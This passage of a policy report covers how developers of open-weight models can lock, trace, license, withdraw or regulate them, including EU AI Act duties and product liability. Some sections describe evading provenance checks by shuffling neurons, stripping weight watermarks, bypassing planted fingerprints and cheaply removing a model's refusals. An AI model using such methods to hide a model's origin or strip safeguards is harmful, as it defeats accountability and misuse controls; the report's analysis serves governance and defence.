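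Some schemes lock a model so that it gives useless answers without a secret key. According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), fine-tuning often overwrites the lock and restores full access for everyone. A company that regularly updates its model would have to lock and redistribute it after each update. The paper proposes a lock designed to survive such updates.

Casper and colleagues discuss two further options. A developer can publish most of the layers and run the rest on its own server, but the two parts must then communicate for every token, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. The developer can also encrypt the model in a way that allows calculation on encrypted numbers, but current tools can do this only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times smaller than GLM-5.3.

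### Tying weights to hardware

Hardware can protect weights that the recipient runs on its own machine. The developer sends the weights encrypted, and the machine decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that even the machine's owner cannot look into. Before releasing the key, the developer's server checks a signed report from the chip showing what software it is running, a step known as attestation. The recipient can then use the model without sending its data to anyone, but it can copy or fine-tune the weights only if the approved software allows it. The developer could also require the machine to renew its key regularly, so that it can later withdraw the model by refusing to renew.

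This no longer has to make a model much slower. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for most queries on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Gomes cautions that most systems of this type still run on ordinary processors, which limits their use for large models. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two tighter forms of protection. One makes the model run correctly only on a chip with a particular physical fingerprint. The other builds the weights permanently into the silicon, so nobody can separate the model from the machine.

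Trusted execution environments have known weaknesses, including attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. They also protect the weights only while the weights stay inside, so if one recipient extracted a readable copy, it could spread as freely as the first LLaMA model did. A user can still try to use prompts to get around the model's refusals, because the hardware controls access to the weights but doesn't affect how the model responds.

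Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to help only in niche cases, since it needs specialised equipment that smaller developers may be unable to afford. They do not consider a hardware-locked model an open-weight release, because users cannot run it independently. Hardware locking would better suit a developer that wants to let hospitals or banks run a closed model on their own premises.

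## Can a developer restrict, trace or withdraw a released model?

A developer that publishes weights without a technical lock can still set conditions in a licence, look for people who break them, and try to get copies taken down. But the conditions have little force unless the developer can find out who broke them and make those people stop.

### What the licences require

The table compares the licence terms of several well-known models. Its main sources are Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) and its own 2026 licence for Kimi K3. Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) allow most uses but ban a list of harmful ones. The table shows the version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

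| Licence | Limits on use | Credit | Duty to pass terms on | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Acceptable use policy; companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | "Built with Llama"; names of derived models must start with "Llama" | Yes, with a copy of the agreement | Meta may end it after a breach, and the recipient must delete the model |
| Gemma 3 and earlier | Prohibited use policy | Notice file; modified files marked | Yes, as an enforceable term | Google may end it after a breach, and the recipient must delete the model and its derivatives |
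| RAIL (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | List of banned uses | Notices kept; modified files marked | Yes, as an enforceable term | Copyright permission is irrevocable |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2 and K2.5) | None | Notice kept; the biggest products must display the model's name | Notice only | No clause |
| Kimi K3 | Large hosting businesses need a separate agreement | As for Kimi K2 | Notice only | No clause |
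| MIT | None | Notice kept | Notice only | No clause |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Notices kept; modified files marked | Copy of the licence | Patent rights end for anyone who sues over patents in the work |

Meta counts a company's users in the month before Llama 4's release, so a company that reaches 700 million later needs no permission. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. This applies to every Llama 4 model Meta released, since all of them are multimodal, although Europeans may use products that contain them. Google's older terms are the broadest, because their definition of a derivative also includes a model trained on Gemma's answers to imitate Gemma.

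Google, Meta and Moonshot all changed their licensing in 2026. In April Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, making it the first Gemma model with a standard open-source licence. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says developers therefore don't have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". The older terms still cover earlier Gemma models. In August Meta also chose Apache 2.0 for its new model Muse Glimmer, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Competition was part of the reason. Fortune (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling for the removal of hurdles that hold back American open models against foreign rivals.

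Moonshot, by contrast, has made its licence stricter. Kimi K2 and K2.5 used the MIT licence with one added clause, which applied to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. With Kimi K3, released in July, Moonshot stopped calling its licence a version of MIT, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Under the new licence, a company that sells access to language models must sign an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million a year. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

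None of these changes gives a developer more control over misuse. Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer have no list of banned uses, and Kimi K3's licence only requires users to obey the law. Its main restriction protects Moonshot's revenue. That kind of term is the easiest to enforce, because a hosting company has to advertise the model to sell it. Willison counted seven providers offering Kimi K3 soon after its release, most of them at Moonshot's own price. This is consistent with their having signed agreements, but doesn't prove it.

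### Whether the terms bind anyone

A licence gives permission to do something that the law would otherwise forbid. For most software that law is copyright, which may not cover weights. Copyright protects original expression by a human author, and no human chooses the numbers in a weights file. The US Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work alone does not earn copyright, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that the author must be human. Developers can argue that they chose the data, the architecture and the training settings, much as a photographer chooses the subject and the light. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley concluded in 2024 that weights are largely not copyrightable. They also found no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its model's terms.

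It is also uncertain whether European law protects weights. Britain protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, but weights would still have to count as a type of work that the statute covers. The EU has a separate database right that protects investment in collecting existing data but not in creating new data, and weights look more like new data.

Without copyright in the weights, a developer must rely on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose Ana clicks "I accept", downloads Llama 4 and posts a copy on a file-sharing site, where Ben finds it. Meta can sue Ana for breaking the agreement. The agreement also says that anyone who uses the model accepts its terms, but American courts usually want evidence that a user had clear notice of the terms, and Ben may never have seen them. If Meta owned copyright in the weights, it could sue Ben as well,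 because copying them without permission would be unlawful whether or not he had accepted the terms. Meta asserted such a right in March 2023, after the first LLaMA model leaked, when it sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice against a script that downloaded the weights.

Even the claim against Ana could fail in the United States, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. An appeals court used this rule in 2022 to reject a case by the lyrics site Genius, which had accused Google of copying lyrics in breach of the site's terms. Henderson and Lemley warn that a judge could treat contract claims over copied weights the same way.

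The wording of a licence can leave it unclear which uses are covered. In Duan (2025), *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a contributor to an open-source mailing list asked whether someone who used Moonshot's Kimi only to clean a dataset, then trained another model on it, would have to display Kimi's name. The licence did not define "derivative works". Moonshot's newer licence doesn't define the term either, though it carefully defines the hosting business.

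### How terms get lost

The Llama, Gemma and RAIL licences are meant to bind people like Ben by requiring each distributor to pass the terms on. Distributors often fail to do so. In 2025 James Jewitt and colleagues checked the licences of 1.6 million models and 364,000 datasets on Hugging Face and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of cases where a model went into an application, developers dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing the work on permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the survey of 1.86 million models, found the same shift to permissive terms among models derived from other models, often in breach of the parent's licence.

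Recipients often fail to meet even the light requirements of permissive licences. In a 2026 follow-up audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that about 96% of the models they examined lacked the required licence text, and that only about 6% of applications kept the required notices from the models they used. Much of this is probably carelessness, since a hobbyist who uploads a modified model can pick a licence from a menu without reading the original model's licence. Whether or not the mislabelling is deliberate, someone who takes a model labelled "MIT" has no reason to look for a list of banned uses.

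Large companies also ignore licence terms. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.1 models required the names of derived models to begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek listed one of its distilled models publicly on Hugging Face as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek credited Meta's model in the name, but broke the letter of the rule by not putting "Llama" first.

### Two cases that came to light

In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, and presented it as its own work. Within hours a developer using the name Fynn had traced it to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed the Cursor program's traffic through a local server and read the requests. The model's identifier contained "kimi-k2p5-rl", which pointed to Kimi K2.5 and reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon did so again. The company confirmed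 the link to Kimi the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger said it should have named the base model from the start.

Cursor had heavily modified Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the company's research team, describes continued pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning that updated every weight. Cursor said its own training accounted for about three quarters of the total compute. The team had chosen Kimi K2.5 after testing candidates on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, and how well they tracked a program's state.

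It is less clear whether Cursor broke the licence. The Kimi K2.5 clause, as quoted by Willison, required the biggest products to "prominently display" the model's name. Cursor had announced annual revenue of over $1 billion the previous November, or more than $80 million a month, well above the $20 million threshold. But Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. If a separate agreement replaced the public licence, the duty to display the name may never have applied. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 now exempts anyone who gets the model through a "certified" hosting partner, which would cover a similar arrangement if the host were certified.

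The other case concerned the ban on military use in Meta's policy for its Llama models. In November 2024 Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence that Chinese researchers had built on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Two of the three institutions involved belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta called the work unauthorised but had no means of stopping it. The researchers already had the weights, and they worked for a foreign army that was unlikely to comply with a legal demand from Meta. Within days Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

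A label in Cursor's web traffic revealed the origin of its model, and a paper by ChatBIT's makers revealed the origin of theirs. Neither original developer discovered this by examining the model. A company that hid the label, or an army that did not publish, might have escaped notice.

### Testing where a model came from

Technical tests of a model's provenance look for evidence that survives renaming and further training. The most reliable kind compares two sets of weights. In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues devised one that relies on the order of the neurons in a layer, which is arbitrary because swapping two neurons along with all their connections doesn't change the model's answers. If two models were trained from separate random starting values, similar neurons will therefore be in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's order.

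The test measures how similar models A and B are, then shuffles B's neurons many times and measures again:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar to A) / (1 + number of shuffled copies)

If the models are unrelated, the real B is no more likely than any shuffled copy to score highest, so p is the exact probability of getting a result that strong by chance. Even ten neurons can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and real layers have thousands. The investigator can therefore set a very strict threshold, which is necessary when checking many models. At a threshold of 1%, a search through 200,000 unrelated models would produce about 2,000 false matches.

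Someone can hide a model's origin from the simple test by shuffling the model's neurons before publishing it. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that shuffling does not affect. It pairs neurons that respond alike in the two models, repeats the pairing with different activations from the same layer, and checks whether the two pairings agree. This test does not give an exact probability, although its results behaved like one in their experiments. Neither test can show which model was derived from the other, or whether both were derived from a third, so the developer must also show that its own model came first.

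A similarity score means little without such a baseline. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, and accused Huawei of adapting Qwen. Huawei denied it. Two large models of similar design may well show a correlation this high without a common origin.

### When only the answers are available

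The weights of a hosted product such as Composer 2 are private, so an investigator has to work from its answers. One method is to give the same prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, count how often they choose the same next token, and check whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. Ivica Nikolić and colleagues tested this method in 2025 on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights.

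The original developer can also use its secret training data as evidence that another model descends from its own. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. In 2025, Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues used this to check whether a suspect model gives higher probabilities to documents that the developer's model saw later. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model's probabilities should not correlate with the training order. For 100,000 documents, the measured correlation would then vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.003. A correlation of 0.02 would be more than six standard deviations from zero, with less than one chance in a billion of arising by luck. Recipients can't check the model's history without the data, but the developer can prove descent if it kept a record of the order.

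A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, which is a harmless form of backdoor. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the expected answer to each secret prompt, its chance of matching at least five out of ten would be about 1 in 4 trillion. But each time the developer uses a prompt, it reveals that prompt to the host, which can then block it. To deal with this, Anshul Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B in 2025 without noticeably harming the model. Later that year, Nasery and other colleagues showed that a determined host could completely bypass ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful.

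### Watermarks

A watermark in the weights is a hidden pattern in the numbers themselves. In a method that Yusuke Uchida and colleagues published in 2017, the developer chooses secret lists of multipliers X and trains the network so that each one yields a chosen bit:

bit j = 1 if X_j1·w_1 + X_j2·w_2 + … > 0, and 0 otherwise

Unrelated weights would match a 64-bit watermark by chance about once in 2⁶⁴ cases. In tests on image-recognition networks, the watermark survived fine-tuning and stayed complete after the researchers deleted 65% of the weights. But the decoder relies on each weight being in its original position. In 2023, Yifan Yan and colleagues removed the watermarks of nine published schemes by rearranging and rescaling neurons in ways that left a network's answers unchanged.

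Other watermarks mark the text a model writes, to help trace misuse when nobody knows which model produced it. A common version uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step and favours the green ones. If half of all tokens are green, ordinary text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7. A text of that length with 140 green tokens is almost certainly watermarked. On a hosted model, the software that picks each token adds the watermark, but a recipient of the weights can replace that software. Chenchen Gu and colleagues trained the weights to produce the pattern without it, but further training on ordinary text removed the pattern.

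The table gives the results that researchers report for each approach.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Errors | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights (Zhu and colleagues) | Both sets of weights | Found every related pair among 210 pairs of models | Still worked after long fine-tuning |
| Comparing answers (Nikolić and colleagues) | Access to both models | 5–10% of matches were wrong; 10–20% of derived models missed | Tested on real adapted models |
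| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The suspect's probabilities and the record of training order | Chance below about one in 100 million for all but six of over 40 models | Tested on fine-tuned models |
| Planted fingerprints (Nasery and colleagues) | Access to the suspect and the secret prompts | Very low by chance if several prompts match | Many survived fine-tuning, but not a host trying to evade them |
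| Text watermark in the weights (Gu and colleagues) | A sample of text | Falls as the text gets longer | Lost after fine-tuning on ordinary text |

As with scans for backdoors, most of the matches that Nikolić and colleagues' method finds would be false if few of the models searched were descendants. The tests also didn't cover anything quite like Composer 2, whose adaptation used about three times as much compute as the original training.

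All of these methods also require a suspect product or text to test. They can settle a dispute over it, but they cannot find a copy that someone runs in private. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accepts that developers cannot trace misuse of a released model to its source, and regards any label built into the weights as removable. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which has a commercial reason to make the problem look manageable, so the admission has some credibility.

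### Taking a model down: Stable Diffusion 1.5

The American company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Its developers had trained it on parts of LAION-5B, the German non-profit LAION's public collection of 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the web.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the LAION-5B dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse. Because the dataset was too large to inspect by eye and most researchers cannot legally view such images, Thiel started with entries that LAION's software had scored as probably unsafe. He checked them with PhotoDNA, a tool that compares an image's digital signature with those of known abuse images. He then searched for entries similar to the matches and had child-protection organisations check the results. He found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations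 had confirmed 1,008. That is about one suspected entry in 1.8 million, but the true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and PhotoDNA can match only images already on its lists.

The search was possible only because LAION had published the data. Outsiders could not search the training sets of closed image generators such as Midjourney, whose makers keep them private. Those sets may be cleaner or worse. Unfortunately, the developer that discloses its data therefore takes the blame for problems its secretive competitors may share.

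LAION withdrew the collection within days and published a cleaned version in August 2024. This helped anyone who trained a new model, but it did not change the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thiel could not establish how much the illegal images had affected the model. The model might have produced abuse images without them, by combining what it had learned about children with what it had learned from adult pornography. The Stanford report still recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards.

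Runway removed the model from its Hugging Face page on 29 August 2024, eight months after the report. The company described the removal as a planned retirement of old research models and did not mention the abuse images. By then people had been downloading the model for nearly two years and had built thousands of other models on it. Another account soon put a copy on Hugging Face, labelled as a mirror of the deleted page.

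The licence gave Runway no way to recall those copies. Anyone who used the model to exploit children breached the RAIL terms, but those terms make the copyright permission irrevocable, so people who obeyed them could keep the model and pass it on. The terms also reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", as Google's older Gemma terms do, but that right has no practical effect on a downloaded model.

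Casper and colleagues accept that taking a model off its main page can still make it much less accessible. Casual users lose the obvious download link, and automated programs that fetch the model from that address stop working. Releasing a corrected version also helps, but Tse and colleagues point out that it works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it, and somebody who wants the harmful behaviour will not.

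### What an order to delete can reach

Courts and regulators can force a company to delete a model as well as data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to build facial recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and the models it had trained on them. This remedy works well when a company keeps its models on its own servers, since deleting those files removes the model from use.

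An order to delete a model works less well once other people have copies. In 2023 the FTC required the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition images and the algorithms built from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. Rite Aid could name those parties because they were its suppliers. A developer of an open-weight model usually has no list of the people who downloaded it. A US injunction normally binds only the parties to the case, their staff and agents, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It does not bind a stranger who downloaded the model a year earlier and who may live in another country.

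Hosting sites are easier to reach, because they are few and have business addresses. A court with authority over Hugging Face could make it remove every copy on its site. But if a million people had already downloaded the model and 99.9% of them voluntarily deleted it, a thousand people would still have copies, and any one of them could put the model back on a file-sharing network.

European privacy law has similar limits. Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, a regulator can in some circumstances order a company to delete a model that it developed by processing personal data unlawfully. A company that erases personal data must also notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and notifying people who downloaded a model anonymously is usually impossible.

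A legal order or settlement may not cover a model's weights. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator barred DeepSeek from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the R1 weights were still on Hugging Face. Their availability did little to undermine the order's purpose, because the regulator was concerned about what the company did with users' data, and someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing. When Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit by book authors in 2025, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but not to destroy its models.

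A law against possessing a model applies to everyone in the country, including people no court has named. The British government proposed such a law in February 2025 for AI tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse. Police could act against an offender who has a modified image generator on a private computer, but they would first have to find the computer. The proposal covers only tools made for that purpose, so owners of the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 would not have to delete their copies.

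## Who answers for an adapted model?

Suppose a Belgian company fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer patients' questions about their medicines, and the product tells someone to take ten times the right dose. The error could come from a web page in the original developer's pretraining data, from the company's own examples, or from an unforeseen effect of combining the two. The developer has the pretraining data but may never have heard of the product. The company can check its own examples but not the pretraining data, and the injured patient can check neither.

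*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split in general terms: people can fine-tune a model without knowing how it was built, and its builders need not know who will fine-tune it or why. Legal scholars call this the problem of many hands. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that laws which rely on providers to disclose information do not adequately solve it. Regulation such as the EU AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong, while liability law determines who compensates the patient afterwards.

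### The provider's duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most duties for a model on its provider. The provider develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or free. The main guide to these rules is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. If a developer uploads weights to a public site, the developer, not the site, is the provider. Developers outside the EU have the same duties once their models reach the EU market.

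The duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission includes any model that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about that many operations, so the rule covers most of the models in this report. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also place a smaller model in that class.

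| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | The same, under a qualifying open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
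| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold. DeepSeek-R1 is below the threshold. By DeepSeek's figures, the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Both models were on the market before August 2025, so their developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

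Models with systemic risk get no exemption because the reasons for granting one don't make a highly capable model less dangerous. EU lawmakers reasoned that a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use has already revealed a good deal, and that free models help research and business. The European Commission (2025) also keeps a model in the systemic-risk class even if its developer has added safeguards, which is sensible for open-weight models because recipients can remove them.

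### The recipients whom the exemption leaves uninformed

The exemption removes the duty that would help recipients most, which is to document the model for companies that build on it. This documentation must cover the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected it, according to the European Commission's published answers on the guidelines. A company that builds on a closed model through a programming interface is entitled to this information, but a company that downloads an exempt open-source model is not, even though it can't see the data either.

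In the guidelines, the Commission concedes that an open-source release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data", and gives this as the reason open-source developers must still publish a training summary and have a copyright policy. The same reasoning would justify requiring them to inform downstream companies, but the Act exempts them from that duty.

One argument for the exemption is that a university group that publishes a free model may have no staff to write and update documentation for strangers, and might not publish at all if it had to. Another is that recipients can test the weights directly, which customers of a closed service cannot do, though tests seldom reveal where an error came from.

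Whether a developer qualifies depends on the licence, which must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A limit based on the number of users disqualifies a licence, so Llama 4's fails because of its threshold of 700 million users. A requirement to buy a separate commercial licence also disqualifies a licence, so Kimi K3's terms for hosting companies probably fail. Proportionate bans on dangerous uses are acceptable. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences qualify. When Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0 in 2026, recipients gained freedom to use the models but may have lost a right to information about them, unless the models count as posing systemic risk.

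A developer can also try to stay outside the Act by clearly excluding the EU in its terms. Under the guidelines, a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider and would have to provide a summary of training data it has never seen.

### What the training summary contains

The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers use it to report the types of content in their training data and the amount, in broad ranges. They name the large public datasets they used and say whether they licensed private data, used data from their own customers or generated text with other models. For web data they collected, they describe their crawlers and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers also describe how they respected copyright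 owners' objections and removed illegal content.

If a developer collected text from 2 million domains, its list would include 200,000 of them. The Belgian company could probably find a large medical publisher there, but not a small patients' forum. Even if the forum were on the list, the summary would not show which of its pages the developer had used or what information they contained about the dose.

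Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such summaries will not bring accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset stay hidden. In the dose example, a recipient would want to know whether the developer had checked medical pages for accuracy, which a list of domains does not show. The summary is more useful to a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer collected its articles.

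### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents, test models, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes many of the summaries published by then as sketchy. The Commission did not name the companies,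 so outsiders cannot tell how many of them publish weights.

Enforcement had apparently not gone beyond questions by late November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and an open letter urging the EU to move on to testing, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Staffing may limit what the EU AI Office can enforce. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says the unit that oversees systemic-risk models is small and cites a recommendation to expand supervision to at least 160 staff by 2030.

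Companies that build on a model can now complain to the office about its provider. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists poor documentation, copyright policy and cybersecurity among the grounds. A recipient of an exempt model can complain if the training summary is missing, but not if the developer gave it no other information, because the developer had no duty to give any.

### When a recipient becomes a provider

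The Act itself does not state when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The guidelines reserve this for modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and offer a test based on computing:

operations used for the modification > ⅓ × operations used to train the original model

A recipient whose changes exceed the threshold takes on a provider's duties, but only for the modification. It must document what it changed and summarise the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The recipient must then notify the Commission and assess the modified model's risks.

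Take a company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, this takes

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

A third of Meta's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations is about 1.3 × 10²⁵, some 50,000 times more. To reach that figure, the company would have to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used. Very few recipients could afford that. Cursor is a rare exception. By its own figures, it put three times as much computing into Composer 2 as Moonshot had put into the original model, which is nine times the threshold.

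If a recipient neither knows nor can estimate how much computing went into the original model, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. These fallback thresholds can be much stricter. For example, training a model with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A recipient who continues pretraining it on 100 billion tokens uses 4.2 × 10²², far below a third of the original. But if the recipient cannot determine the original figure, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10²² and the recipient becomes a provider. The training summary may not help the recipient estimate that figure, because one of its size ranges runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

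The table applies the test to several changes.

| Change | Operations | Threshold | Crosses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Removing GLM-5.3's refusals, as Anthropic did | About 3 × 10²¹ | At least 3.3 × 10²² | No |
| Quantising any model | Almost none | At least 3.3 × 10²² | No |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2 | Three times the original | A third of the original | Yes |

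The estimate for GLM-5.3 assumes that Anthropic's 2,200 chip-hours ran at the speed Meta reported for its own chips. Even at the lowest possible threshold, a company that published such a version would have used only about a tenth of the computing needed to become its provider. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, since the changes that matter most for safety need hardly any computing. The test also errs in the other direction, because a university that trained a small model on a vast collection of harmless Finnish text could become a provider without making the model any more dangerous.

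The Commission chose a relative measure so that the same rule applies to people who modify small models and large ones, and it says it may revise the rule as the technology changes. It also calls the test "indicative", so a regulator could argue that someone who removes a model's refusals has significantly changed its systemic risk, however little compute they used. But in its published answers, the Commission tells companies that they become providers "specifically" when they exceed one third, and a company could reasonably rely on that. The test would fit the stated aim better if it also took into account whether the modifier had removed safeguards or advertised the model as uncensored.

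One reason the guidelines give for the threshold is that the original developer cannot foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer of a systemic-risk model should account in its own risk assessment for smaller, predictable changes, including the removal of refusals. Nobody has a similar duty for a model below the systemic-risk threshold.

In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick advises companies to keep a running total of the computing power they use to modify a model, in case several small changes together amount to a new one.

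A recipient can also acquire duties because of what it builds. The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, which depend on the system's use rather than the amount of computing involved. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a company whose modification produces a high-risk system may become that system's provider, and the original supplier may then have to help it comply. The provider must examine training data for errors and bias. A recruitment company can do this for its own examples but not for somebody else's pretraining text. The EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

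### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act gives the injured patient no right to compensation, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive does for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must prove the injury, a defect in the product and a link between them, but not that anybody was careless. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, so someone whose AI agent makes a bad investment would need another legal basis to claim.

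The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The Belgian company is the manufacturer of its medicines assistant and is liable if the assistant is defective. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective, and a model built into an application would plausibly count as a component. It is less certain that a downloaded weights file counts as a product by itself. The directive excludes pure information, such as the text of an e-book, and a developer might argue that a list of numbers is closer to pure information than to working software.

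If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. This leaves the companies, rather than the patient, to work out whose data caused the error.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no test of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. This test has no computing threshold, so a recipient could use too little computing power to become a provider under the AI Act and still be liable as a manufacturer for the same change.

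The directive gives each party a defence. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the product maker's instructions. A modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect concerns a part of the product its modification did not affect. The second defence is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but much harder to apply to a model, because fine-tuning changes weights that every answer uses. The Belgian company could test the original model and show that it already gave the wrong dose. If only the adapted version makes the mistake, the company would struggle to blame the pretraining data without seeing it.

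Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, courts can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. An original developer sued by a patient therefore cannot simply keep its training records secret. Collecting damages from a developer with no office or assets in the EU would be harder, although the directive lets claimants sue importers in some cases.

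Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. If a volunteer group made the base model, the Belgian company alone would have to compensate the patient. The exemption is less clear for companies such as Alibaba, which gives away weights and also sells cloud services for running them. That looks commercial even though the download is free, but courts have not yet decided.

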